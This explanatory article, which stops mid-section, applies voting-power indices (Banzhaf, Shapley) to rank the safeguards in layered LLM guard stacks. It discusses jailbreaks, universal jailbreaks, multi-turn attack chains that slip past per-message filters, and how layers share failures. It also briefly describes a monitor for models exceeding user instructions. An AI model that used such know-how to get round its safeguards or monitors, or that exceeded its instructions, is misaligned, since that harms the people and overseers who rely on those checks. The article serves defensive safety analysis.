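# Banzhaf and Shapley power indices for ranking the safeguards in a layered AI guard stack

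## What is a layered guard stack, and why rank its safeguards?

A guard stack is a set of safeguards that a developer places around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to keep it from giving harmful help. A safeguard is any component that can block or alter a request or a response. Developers use several because none of them stops every jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Each safeguard costs something to run, so the stack's operator will eventually want to know which ones matter most. Power indices from voting theory, the best known of which are the Banzhaf and Shapley indices, measure how often one voter's presence changes the outcome of a vote. The same arithmetic can in principle measure how often one safeguard's presence turns a successful attack into a blocked one.

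### The path of a request

When a user sends a request to a chatbot, an input filter checks it first. The filter may be a list of rules, a small trained classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless) or a second language model. If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which may refuse it because its developer trained it to. This refusal training counts as a safeguard even though it is inside the model. While the model writes its answer, an activation probe can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, and flag patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. An output classifier checks the text of the answer. A monitor checks the whole conversation, or an account's behaviour over a longer period, and can end the conversation or suspend the account.

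Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, sort these components by when they act (before, during or after the model's own processing) and by how much text they consider at once, from single words to a full session. They count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the model's own training and the guardrail, their word for a safeguard outside the model. By extension, an attack on a stack of any size must get past every safeguard, because one block stops a request even if all the others let it through. One mistaken block therefore also leaves a harmless request unanswered. On a fixed set of requests, adding a safeguard that only blocks can never let more attacks through or reduce the number of harmless requests turned away.

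The breach rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attempted attacks that obtain harmful output. It differs from the share of attacks that get past one particular filter, which Wang and colleagues record separately, because the model may still refuse what the filter lets through. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that get no answer.

A breach rate depends on both the stack and the attacks used to test it, and it can change a great deal when the attacks change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, reports results for a universal jailbreak produced by automated searches. A universal jailbreak is one that works across many requests without a redesign. Under this jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking turned off, 10.0% with the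 safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had more insight into the safeguards than an ordinary user has, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

An attack chain is a jailbreak attempt spread over several steps or turns. Chains can help the defender. OpenAI argues that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn must put in rapidly increasing effort and gets worse work out of the model. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which remove the need for a new one each turn. But chains can also help the attacker, since each step may look permissible by itself and only the combination does harm. A filter that checks one message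 at a time sees little evidence of such an attack, so detection depends on monitors that cover a whole conversation or account.

### A stack in use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a real stack in some detail, as it stood in September 2026, before the successor model covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, so the company strengthened its safeguards.

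The innermost layer is refusal training. OpenAI tested it by itself on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because attacker programs had designed the prompts to break earlier models. OpenAI can also switch the model to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers risky.

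OpenAI places activation classifiers around the model in higher-risk settings. If one fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A two-tier monitor scans all conversations. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber risk. It passes whatever it flags to the second tier, a language model that judges responses against a list of threats and does the blocking. OpenAI also reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them.

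The card also describes a misalignment monitor, which checks whether the model itself is exceeding its user's instructions, a different danger from a jailbreak. The monitor runs while the model works and can pause it, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions may occur before the monitor intervenes.

Not every box in such a diagram is a safeguard under the one-block rule. The topic classifier, for example, never blocks anything. If neither it nor anything else escalates a conversation, the second tier does not review that conversation. The two tiers are therefore better counted as one safeguard that works only when both parts work.

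### Defence in depth

Engineers call this kind of layering defence in depth. A designer puts several barriers in the way of a threat so that the failure of one is not fatal. The protection this adds depends on which attacks each barrier misses, as well as how many. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are statistically independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second safeguard adds nothing and the breach rate stays at 10%. If they have no misses in common, the breach rate is zero.

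Developers try to make their layers differ. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating them. Anthropic combines a probe on the model's activations with a classifier that reads the conversation as text, and its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each catches things the other misses. Separate training may make layers fail differently, but it doesn't show that they do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that security researchers had recommended stacking without measuring whether any two language-model safeguards failed independently. In the paper's own measurements of a seven-layer stack, the layers did not fail independently.

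### What a layer costs

Safeguards use computing power and can refuse harmless queries, so an operator needs to know which ones matter. Anthropic found that its first generation of input and output classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing requirements by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A later design, which examined each request together with its answer, more than halved successful attempts by human testers and needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then screened exchanges with a probe that needs little computing power, and ran the more demanding classifier only on suspicious ones. This reduced the added computing requirement to about 1% and the refusal rate on harmless queries to 0.05%.

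Safeguards also add delay, which Wang and colleagues measure as the average response time with a safeguard minus the average without it. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI also published results from SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk. In those tests, the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that ought to be refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

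Someone therefore has to decide which layer to strengthen, which to drop and which needs a backup. Operators already run the same model in different configurations, where a configuration is the set of safeguards that are switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, with additional safeguards on the form for general use. Configurations can also arise by accident or oversight. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Any protection those conversations had must have come from other layers, and an operator would want to know in advance how much protection those layers provide.

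### Two meanings of "pivotal"

We can call a safeguard pivotal if a lot depends on it. There are two obvious ways to measure this, and they can give completely different results. A safeguard's solo contribution is the number of attacks it blocks when it is the only one switched on. Its leave-one-out contribution is the number of additional attacks that get through when an operator removes it from the full stack.

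Take 100 attacks that would all succeed against an unguarded model. Filter A blocks 80 of them. Filter B is an exact copy of A, and filter C blocks 10 of the 20 attacks that A and B miss. With all three filters on, 10 attacks succeed.

| Safeguard | Solo contribution | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 80 | 0 |
| Filter B (copy of A) | 80 | 0 |
| Filter C | 10 | 10 |

A and B look vital and C looks minor when judged by solo contribution, but an operator who drops C on that evidence doubles the number of breaches from 10 to 20. Leave-one-out contribution makes A and B both look useless, because dropping either one alone adds no breaches, but dropping both lets 90 attacks through.

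Something close to this happens in practice. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately hard test set, the monitor in GPT-5.6 flagged 74.9% of risky cybersecurity activity by checking prompts, 79.8% by checking the model's responses, and 80.6% overall. OpenAI does not explain how it combines the two checks, but the overall figure is higher than either, so a conversation most likely counts as caught if either check flags it. If so, the prompt check has a solo contribution of 74.9 percentage points and a leave-one-out contribution of 0.8. On the same assumption, the prompt check contributes more in biology, with 87.7 points alone and 5.1 on top of the response check.

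SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which the full stack hid a weak layer. SecureBio tested versions of the model with the system-level classifiers on and off, and one of its benchmarks consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. With all production safeguards on, every version refused every request, so testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even without the classifiers. The classifiers' leave-one-out contribution on this benchmark therefore fell from nearly everything to zero because the model had improved, whether or not the classifiers had changed too.

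If each safeguard can block attacks by itself, its solo contribution on a fixed set of attacks is never smaller than its leave-one-out contribution, because any attack that only that safeguard stops in the full stack is one it also stops alone. Two-tier monitors reverse this order. OpenAI's topic classifier blocks nothing without the second tier, so its solo contribution is zero, but removing it would also disable the second tier unless something else escalated conversations.

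Both measures evaluate a safeguard in a single setting, with all the others off or all the others on. In a stack of five safeguards, the other four can be on or off in 16 combinations, and each measure uses only one of them. The Banzhaf and Shapley indices average a safeguard's contribution over all 16, with different weights. No published study seems to have computed either index with the safeguards of a language-model stack as the players, although the idea had appeared in work on intrusion detection in computer networks by 2011. The nearest work applies Shapley values to other players. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) applies them to jailbreak attacks, according to how much each helps a defender build a safer model. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) applies them to 18 language models in a game where any one of them can solve a coding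 problem for the group. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies them to five components of the scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent, across all 32 subsets of those components.

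## How do the Banzhaf and Shapley indices measure pivotal players?

Both indices measure a player's power in a simple game, which consists of a set of players and a rule that classifies every group of players, called a coalition, as winning or losing. The empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and a winning coalition still wins if more players join it. In symbols, $v(S) = 1$ if coalition $S$ wins and $v(S) = 0$ if it loses.

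In a weighted game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. The number of votes can be a poor guide to influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so all three are equally powerful.

The players need not be voters. *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein, 2014) applies both indices to the servers in a computer network, where a coalition wins if it keeps a chosen set of important servers connected. A high index marks a server whose failure would be especially damaging.

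### Counting swings

A player has a swing when joining a losing coalition makes it win. In a game with $n$ players, the players other than $i$ can form $2^{n-1}$ coalitions, counting the empty one. The Banzhaf value of player $i$ is the fraction of these that $i$ can swing:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players, and the bracket equals 1 for a swing and 0 otherwise. The raw, or absolute, Banzhaf value $\beta_i$ is also the probability that player $i$ decides the outcome when every other player tosses a fair coin to choose whether to join. Dividing it by the sum of all the players' raw values gives player $i$'s normalised Banzhaf index, and these indices sum to 1 across all players.

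The Shapley value uses the same brackets with different weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $s$ is the number of players in $S$. To see where the factorials come from, imagine the players joining one at a time in a random order. There are $n!$ possible orders. In each of them, exactly one player's arrival turns the growing coalition from losing to winning, and that player is pivotal. The $s$ players who came before $i$ could have arrived in $s!$ orders, and the players still to come can arrive in $(n-s-1)!$. The Shapley value is therefore the fraction of all orders in which player $i$ is pivotal.

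Take a committee in which A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three.

| Member | Votes | Coalitions the member can swing | Raw Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | {B}, {C}, {B, C} | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | {A} | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | {A} | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

For each member, the other two can form four coalitions (the empty one, each member alone, and both together). A swings three of them. B swings only one, because B makes no difference if A is absent or if C has already joined A. The Shapley value uses the six orders in which the members can join. B completes the majority in ABC, C completes it in ACB, and A is pivotal in the other four. A also has a veto, since B and C have only two votes between them.

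A swing's weight in the Shapley value depends on the size of the coalition. With five players, the Banzhaf value gives each of the 16 coalitions of the other four players a weight of 1/16. The Shapley value gives 1/5 to the empty coalition, 1/5 to the coalition of all four others, and only 1/30 to each of the six coalitions of two, so that each size of coalition gets a total weight of 1/5. Compared with the Banzhaf value, this puts more weight on swings that occur when few or nearly all of the other players have already joined.

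### A measure invented several times

Lionel Penrose published the first scientific treatment of voting power in 1946. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) quotes his definition of a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. If the other voters vote at random, this excess is half the voter's chance of being decisive. In the committee above, B is on the winning side in five of the eight possible votes, which exceeds one half by 1/8, half of B's Banzhaf value. Penrose doubled the measure in 1952, which made it identical to the Banzhaf value. Mainstream writers on voting power hardly mentioned his work until the late 1990s.

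In 1953, Lloyd Shapley defined a value for games in cooperative game theory, the study of how players who work together might divide what they gain. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied it to legislatures, including the US Congress. They wanted to evaluate voting systems in advance, because a system's mathematical structure can hide a bias its designers never intended. They also argued that any other way of measuring power would violate either symmetry (members in equal positions have equal power) or additivity (evaluating two independent parts of a system separately gives the same result as evaluating them together).

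Felsenthal and Machover reject that argument. Shapley's proof covers cooperative games in general and relies on adding games together. The sum of two simple games is usually not a simple game, because a coalition that wins in both has a worth of 2.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965, after the US Supreme Court ruled that one person's vote should be worth as much as another's. Banzhaf counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome and wrote that "No assumptions are made as to the relative likelihood of any combination". Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption there is no reason to count all combinations equally. Banzhaf's *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) applied the technique to voters in the US Electoral College.

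The sociologist James Coleman also invented a version of the Banzhaf index in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), published in a book in 1971. He counted every voting subset once, regardless of the order of voting. He also measured how easily a whole body can act, and found that the original rules of the UN Security Council left it nearly immobilised. According to Napel, Coleman's measures of individual power are rescaled Banzhaf values. They count swings as a share of the cases in which a proposal passes, or of those in which it fails.

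*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) derives the Banzhaf index from axioms and compares it with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a simple game. It also identifies formally equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering. Reliability engineers know the Banzhaf index's count of swings as a form of Birnbaum importance.

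The two indices were developed separately and rest on different ideas of power. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over an outcome, while Shapley and Shubik presented their index as part of a theory about dividing a prize. Shapley wrote that in a voting game "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Felsenthal and Machover object that most votes have no prize for the winners to divide, since a law may benefit or harm everyone. Safeguards have no prize to divide either, so influence is the more natural reading for a guard stack. The Shapley value can still fit this reading, because the mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that it can also be derived as a measure of influence, under a different assumption about how voters behave.

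### The axioms they share and the one they don't

The Banzhaf and Shapley indices share three properties. Both are symmetric, so renaming the players changes nothing, and both give zero to a null player, one who never has a swing. Both also satisfy transfer, which concerns any two voting rules for the same players and two combined rules made from them. Under the first combined rule, a coalition wins if it wins under both original rules. Under the second, it wins if it wins under at least one of them. Transfer means that a player's values under the two original rules add up to the same total as that player's values under the two combined rules.

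The Shapley and raw Banzhaf values share three conditions and differ only in what the players' values must sum to. If the values must sum to 1, the Shapley value is the only index that satisfies all four conditions, as Dubey proved in 1975. If they must instead sum to the total number of swings divided by $2^{n-1}$, the raw Banzhaf value is the only one, as Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979. In the three-member committee, the Shapley values sum to 1 and the raw Banzhaf values sum to 5/4.

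The Shapley value is convenient for dividing a total into shares. If four safeguards together stop 90 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, their Shapley values add up to exactly 90, while their Banzhaf values may add up to more or less.

### Merging players and copying them

The Banzhaf value is instead consistent when players merge. If two players become one and always join coalitions together, the merged player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their original values. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) uses a weaker condition, that a merger never reduces the pair's combined value, and shows that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both this condition and three standard axioms.

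Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, later found that if we require equality, the only other axiom we need for cooperative games in general is that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition must have that amount as their value. For simple games alone, these two axioms are not enough, so Casajus adds a third, which can be the transfer property.

In a game with three identical players, any one of whom is enough to win, a player has a swing only if nobody else has joined. This is true of one of the four coalitions of the others, so each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The first to arrive is always pivotal, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of the players merge, each player in the resulting two-player game has a value of 1/2 under both indices. The merged pair's value equals the sum of its members' old Banzhaf values (1/4 + 1/4) but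 is less than the sum of their old Shapley values (2/3).

Conversely, copying a player raises the combined Shapley value of that player and its copies. Suppose there are two players, either of whom is enough, and we add exact copies of the second. The outcome with everyone present stays the same, but the combined values change as follows.

| Players in the second player's family | Combined Banzhaf value of the family | Combined Shapley value of the family |
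|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4/5 |

A vendor who split one filter into four identical ones could claim 80% of the Shapley credit for the attacks that both its filter and a single rival catch. The Banzhaf value removes this incentive, but its merging rule applies only to pairs, so the family's total stays at 1/2 when the first copy is added and then falls. With four identical filters, nearly every coalition of the other players already wins before a given player joins. An analyst could conclude from the low total that the family matters little, although the four filters together do exactly what the original did.

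Copying a player raises the combined Shapley value of the player and its copy where any one player is enough, but can lower it where a third player is indispensable. In the committee with weights 2, 1 and 1, A must be present, but either B or C can supply the last vote, so B and C are copies of each other. If there were only one of them, that member and A would each have a Shapley value of 1/2. With both present, B and C have 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total. Their combined Banzhaf value is 1/2 in both cases.

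### One function behind both indices

Both indices come from a single function, the multilinear extension, which Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced. Suppose that each player $i$ joins independently with probability $x_i$. The multilinear extension is the probability that the resulting coalition wins:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)$$

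In the committee, A, B and C join with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. A motion passes if A joins and at least one of B and C does, so it passes with probability $f = a(b + c - bc)$. As A becomes more likely to join, this probability rises at the rate $\partial f/\partial a = b + c - bc$, which is the probability that A is decisive.

Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is this slope when every probability is 1/2. For A, that gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before. The Shapley value is the average slope when all the probabilities equal the same number $p$ and $p$ runs from 0 to 1. A's slope is then $2p - p^2$, so its Shapley value is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. B's slope is $p(1-p)$, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4 and its Shapley value is 1/6.

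The slope also gives the two simpler measures from the filter example. It equals the player's solo contribution at $p = 0$, where no other player is present, and the leave-one-out contribution at $p = 1$, where all the others are. For three identical players, any one of whom is enough, the slope is $(1-p)^2$, which falls from 1 at $p = 0$ to 0 at $p = 1$. The Banzhaf value is 1/4, the slope at $p = 1/2$, and the Shapley value is 1/3, the average slope from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$.

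The function also shows what each value assumes about the players' behaviour. The Banzhaf value assumes that each player joins independently with probability one half, which fits election data poorly. In Straffin's version of the Shapley value, all players join with the same randomly drawn probability, so they tend to join or stay out together.

The two indices weight coalitions differently, but this rarely changes the ranking. Napel explains that both put the players in the same order in every weighted game. For simple games that are not weighted, he cites an exception from Straffin in which a bill must pass two chambers. The first has four members, any two of whom can approve it. The second needs three votes, and it has one member with two votes and three members with one each. Calculated from the multilinear extension, the raw Banzhaf value is 12/64 for each member of the first chamber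 and 11/64 for each one-vote member of the second. Their Shapley values are about 0.093 and 0.105, so the order reverses. The agreement in weighted games is also guaranteed only within a single game. If we add up each player's values over several games, the two indices can rank the players differently even if every game is weighted.

### Why shares can mislead

Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) note in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* that only the raw Banzhaf value has a clear interpretation as a probability. Normalising it gives percentage shares that are easy to read, but destroys the transfer property and the merging rule. With three identical players, any one of whom is enough, the normalised index gives each 1/3, so two of them hold 2/3 between them but only 1/2 after merging.

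A player's share can also change when its own influence does not. If the committee's quota rises from three votes to four, all the members must agree. B's raw Banzhaf value stays at 1/4 because B still has one swing, but A's falls from 3/4 to 1/4. B's normalised share therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3, though B is no more likely to decide a vote. Shapley values can also fail to reflect a player's chance of being decisive. Each of five members has a share of 1/5 under both unanimity and simple majority, but a member's chance of being decisive is 1/16 under unanimity and 3/8 under simple majority.

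*How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, a paper by De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues submitted to a 2026 conference, describes what can happen when a government designs a voting system around such shares. It begins with Ontario County, New York, whose board has 21 members from places with very different populations. Since a court decision in 1967, New York counties that use weighted voting have had to match each member's voting power, not the number of votes, to population. One of the researchers used a search to calculate Ontario County's weights. For motions that need three quarters of the vote, the best weights it found gave the Town of Victor 26.5% of the votes, although Victor had only 14.1% of the population and the next largest town had 12.6%. Anyone with more than 25% can block such a motion alone, so Victor got a veto, even though its normalised Banzhaf share almost perfectly matched its share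 of the population.

The cause is the coin-flip assumption. If 21 members toss fair coins, the votes in favour usually add up to about half of the total and rarely come near three quarters. When they do, a large member's extra votes give it relatively few extra swings. The search therefore had to give Victor far more votes to bring its share of the power to 14.1%. De Raaij and colleagues repeated the exercise for all 16 New York counties that use weighted voting, and in seven of them the largest town received a veto that its population did not justify. The International Monetary Fund has a similar distortion. Its quota is 85%, and the United States has 17.5% of the votes but only 6.5% of the normalised Banzhaf power.

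The adaptive Banzhaf index assumes that each player votes yes with a probability equal to the quota instead of 1/2. It therefore measures the slope of the multilinear extension at a different point on the same diagonal. In large games with many small players, adaptive Banzhaf provably makes power proportional to weight under mild conditions. It is the only normalised index that does so at every quota while assuming independent voters and treating them alike. In the New York data, it kept the largest town's weight much closer to its population.

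Adaptive Banzhaf still has two problems. The authors prove that for any fixed probability, there are games in which a player with a tiny target share has a veto, though they expect such cases to be rare when the probability is close to the quota. The index can also change when the set of winning coalitions does not. In the three-member committee, the same coalitions win at quotas of 60% and 70%, but A's normalised share is 7/11 at 60% and 13/19 at 70%.

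The Shapley value may avoid the original problem. In simulations from *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Chang, Chua and Machover, 2005), Shapley–Shubik power approached proportionality to weight at every quota below 100%, while Banzhaf power did so only at 50%. De Raaij and colleagues still prefer a Banzhaf index because they want to measure the influence of voters who decide independently.

Victor's veto arose because the county chose weights to reach a target index. Calculating the index for a given set of safeguards doesn't involve choosing weights, so the same paradox can't arise. The coin-flip assumption still matters. For a safeguard in a stack of ten, the Banzhaf value counts 512 configurations of the other nine, and about 98% of these have at least two of the nine switched off. If the operator normally runs all ten, most of a safeguard's Banzhaf value comes from configurations that the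 operator seldom uses.

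## How does a guard stack become a voting game?

The players are the safeguards, and each coalition is a configuration. We fix one attack that succeeds when every safeguard is off. It can be a recorded request or a whole attack chain treated as one unit. A configuration wins if it blocks that attack.

### The game for a single attack

An operator can run the attack past each safeguard separately and note which ones would block it. These safeguards are the attack's catch set. Since one block is enough, a configuration wins exactly when it contains at least one member of the catch set $C$:

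$$v(S) = 1 \text{ if } S \cap C \neq \emptyset, \text{ and } v(S) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If no safeguard catches the attack, every configuration loses and every safeguard scores zero.

Suppose $c$ of the $n$ safeguards are in the catch set. A member of the catch set has a swing only when the other $c-1$ members are all off. The $n-c$ safeguards that miss the attack can be on or off without affecting this, so the member has $2^{n-c}$ swings among the $2^{n-1}$ configurations of the other safeguards. Its Banzhaf value is therefore

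$$\beta_i = \frac{2^{n-c}}{2^{n-1}} = \frac{1}{2^{c-1}}$$

For the Shapley value, imagine switching the safeguards on one at a time in a random order. The first member of the catch set to come on is pivotal, and each of the $c$ members is equally likely to be first, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{c}$$

Safeguards outside the catch set score zero under both indices. Each member's Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal when the catch set has one or two members. As the set grows further, the Banzhaf value falls faster. With five members, it is 1/16, while the Shapley value is 1/5.

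The same equal split appears in economics. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, considers facilities that each have a cost and a list of users. He asked people who knew no game theory, including high-school students, actors and politicians, how to share the total cost. They all proposed dividing each facility's cost equally among its users, which gives the Shapley value. In a guard stack, each attack corresponds to a facility, and the safeguards that catch it correspond to the facility's users.

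In *The Museum Pass Game and its Value*, Ginsburgh and Zang (2003) studied how museums should share the income from a joint pass. The Shapley value splits each visitor's fee equally among the museums they visited. In their game, a group of museums is worth the number of visitors who went to no museum outside the group. The equivalent for a group of safeguards is the number of attacks that nothing outside the group catches, which is how many would get through if the group were removed from the stack. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are each the same whether we count the blocks gained by adding safeguards to an empty stack or the breaches caused by removing them from a full one.

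### Ten logged attacks

Both indices are linear, so a safeguard's score on a log of attacks is the sum or average of its scores on the individual attacks. Machine-learning researchers already score classifiers this way. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) treats each labelled data point as a separate voting game, which the classifiers win if together they label it correctly, and then averages the Shapley values. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) derives exact formulas for both indices when the most popular label wins. In that game, a wrong vote can cancel a right one, so adding a classifier can make the result worse. The formulas for a guard stack are much simpler because a miss never cancels a block under the one-block rule.

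Take a stack with an input filter I, an output classifier O and a monitor M, and a log of ten attacks.

| Catch set | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| I and O | 4 |
| O only | 3 |
| I, O and M | 2 |
| M only | 1 |

The input filter shares four attacks with one other safeguard and two attacks with two others. Its Shapley score is 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67, and its Banzhaf score is 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 2.5. The same calculation for the other safeguards gives the following scores.

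| Measure | I | O | M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo contribution | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley | 2.67 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

The output classifier ranks first on every measure. The input filter ranks second on three of them but last on leave-one-out, behind the monitor, because the output classifier catches every attack that the input filter catches. The input filter therefore adds nothing while the output classifier is on. When the output classifier is off, adding the input filter to the monitor blocks four more attacks, while adding the monitor to the input filter blocks only one more. The input filter is thus a good backup for the output classifier, but leave-one-out doesn't measure that.

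Whether the input filter deserves the credit depends on how often O is off. Suppose each of the other safeguards is independently on with probability $p$. The input filter then adds $4(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2$ blocks on average, and the monitor adds $1 + 2(1-p)^2$. The input filter adds more blocks until $p$ reaches $3/4$, where the two are equal, and the monitor adds more after that. An operator whose safeguards almost never fail should rank these two by leave-one-out contribution.

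The log must record what every safeguard would have done, even after another has blocked the attack. If the safeguards ran in the order I, O, M and the log recorded only the first block of each attack, it would show six blocks for I, three for O and one for M. Those counts are the marginal contributions for one of the six orders over which the Shapley value averages.

### When the two indices disagree

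The Banzhaf and Shapley indices rank the three safeguards in the same order here, and they can disagree only in stacks of four or more. With three safeguards, the indices differ only on attacks that all three catch, and those attacks add the same amount to each safeguard's score.

Suppose three identical filters catch the same seven attacks, and a fourth filter is the only one to catch two others.

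| Measure | Each identical filter | Fourth filter |
|---|---|---|
| Solo contribution | 7 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley | 2.33 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 1.75 | 2 |

The Shapley index ranks the identical filters joint first, and the Banzhaf index ranks the fourth filter first. Each attack on its own is a weighted game in which every member of the catch set has one vote and the quota is one, so the indices disagree only because the attacks are added together.

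The disagreement is also narrow, because the indices would have given the same ranking if the fourth filter had caught one attack or three. When each of the other filters is on with probability $p$, an identical filter adds $7(1-p)^2$ blocks on average, which falls below 2 once $p$ passes about 0.47. The Banzhaf value uses $p = 0.5$, just above that. At $p = 0.99$, an identical filter adds less than 0.001 blocks, while the fourth filter still adds two.

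### Chance over switches, or chance over votes

Both indices average over random events. In a guard stack, those events could be which safeguards are switched on, or how the safeguards vote when all of them are switched on.

Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, work out the case in which chance decides who is present. They allow each player $i$ its own probability $p_i$ of being present. In a guard stack, a safeguard's score on an attack it catches is then the probability that all the other members of the catch set are off:

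$$\prod_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

Owen's multilinear extension gives each safeguard a probability of running. The Banzhaf value sets every probability to 1/2, and the Shapley value averages over a single probability shared by all the safeguards. Averaging over probabilities chosen separately for each safeguard also gives the Banzhaf value, so it suits an operator who knows nothing about how often each safeguard runs. The Shapley value suits one who knows only that they all run equally often. An operator with real uptime figures can put them into Owen's formula instead of using either value.

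When safeguards are switched on or off at random, their verdicts on each attack stay as logged. If I and O tend to miss the same attacks, the catch sets already reflect this, so the calculation doesn't need to assume that safeguards err independently. It assumes only that they are switched on or off independently, which could be false if, for example, two classifiers run on the same server and go down together.

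Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) explain in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* that voting theorists usually let chance decide the votes. The Banzhaf value uses a fair coin for each voter, and the Shapley value uses one random probability shared by all voters. In a guard stack, this means every safeguard is on and votes at random to block or allow. A single vote to block is enough, so the safeguards are interchangeable and have identical scores. In a stack of three, each gets 1/4 under Banzhaf and 1/3 under Shapley, even if one of them has never blocked anything.

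We could replace the fair coins with measured block rates and still assume independence. In the ten-attack log, I blocks 60% of attacks, O blocks 90% and M blocks 30%. If their verdicts were independent, I would be the only safeguard to block 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 4.2% of attacks, O 25.2% and M 1.2%. The actual figures in the log are 0%, 30% and 10%. Assuming independence therefore ranks the input filter (I) above the monitor (M), although the input filter is never the only safeguard to block an attack. Using the true joint frequencies instead gives the leave-one-out contribution again. For a guard stack, it is better to switch the safeguards on and off at random, because this method uses the whole log and includes the errors that safeguards share.

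### What "absent" means

The game must also specify what happens when a safeguard is off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* how much can depend on this. They studied Barbican, their own research group's gateway, which screens AI agents' tool calls for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text the agent reads). Barbican's early stages send borderline inputs to a neural classifier, and the gateway blocks whatever remains unresolved. Of 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier.

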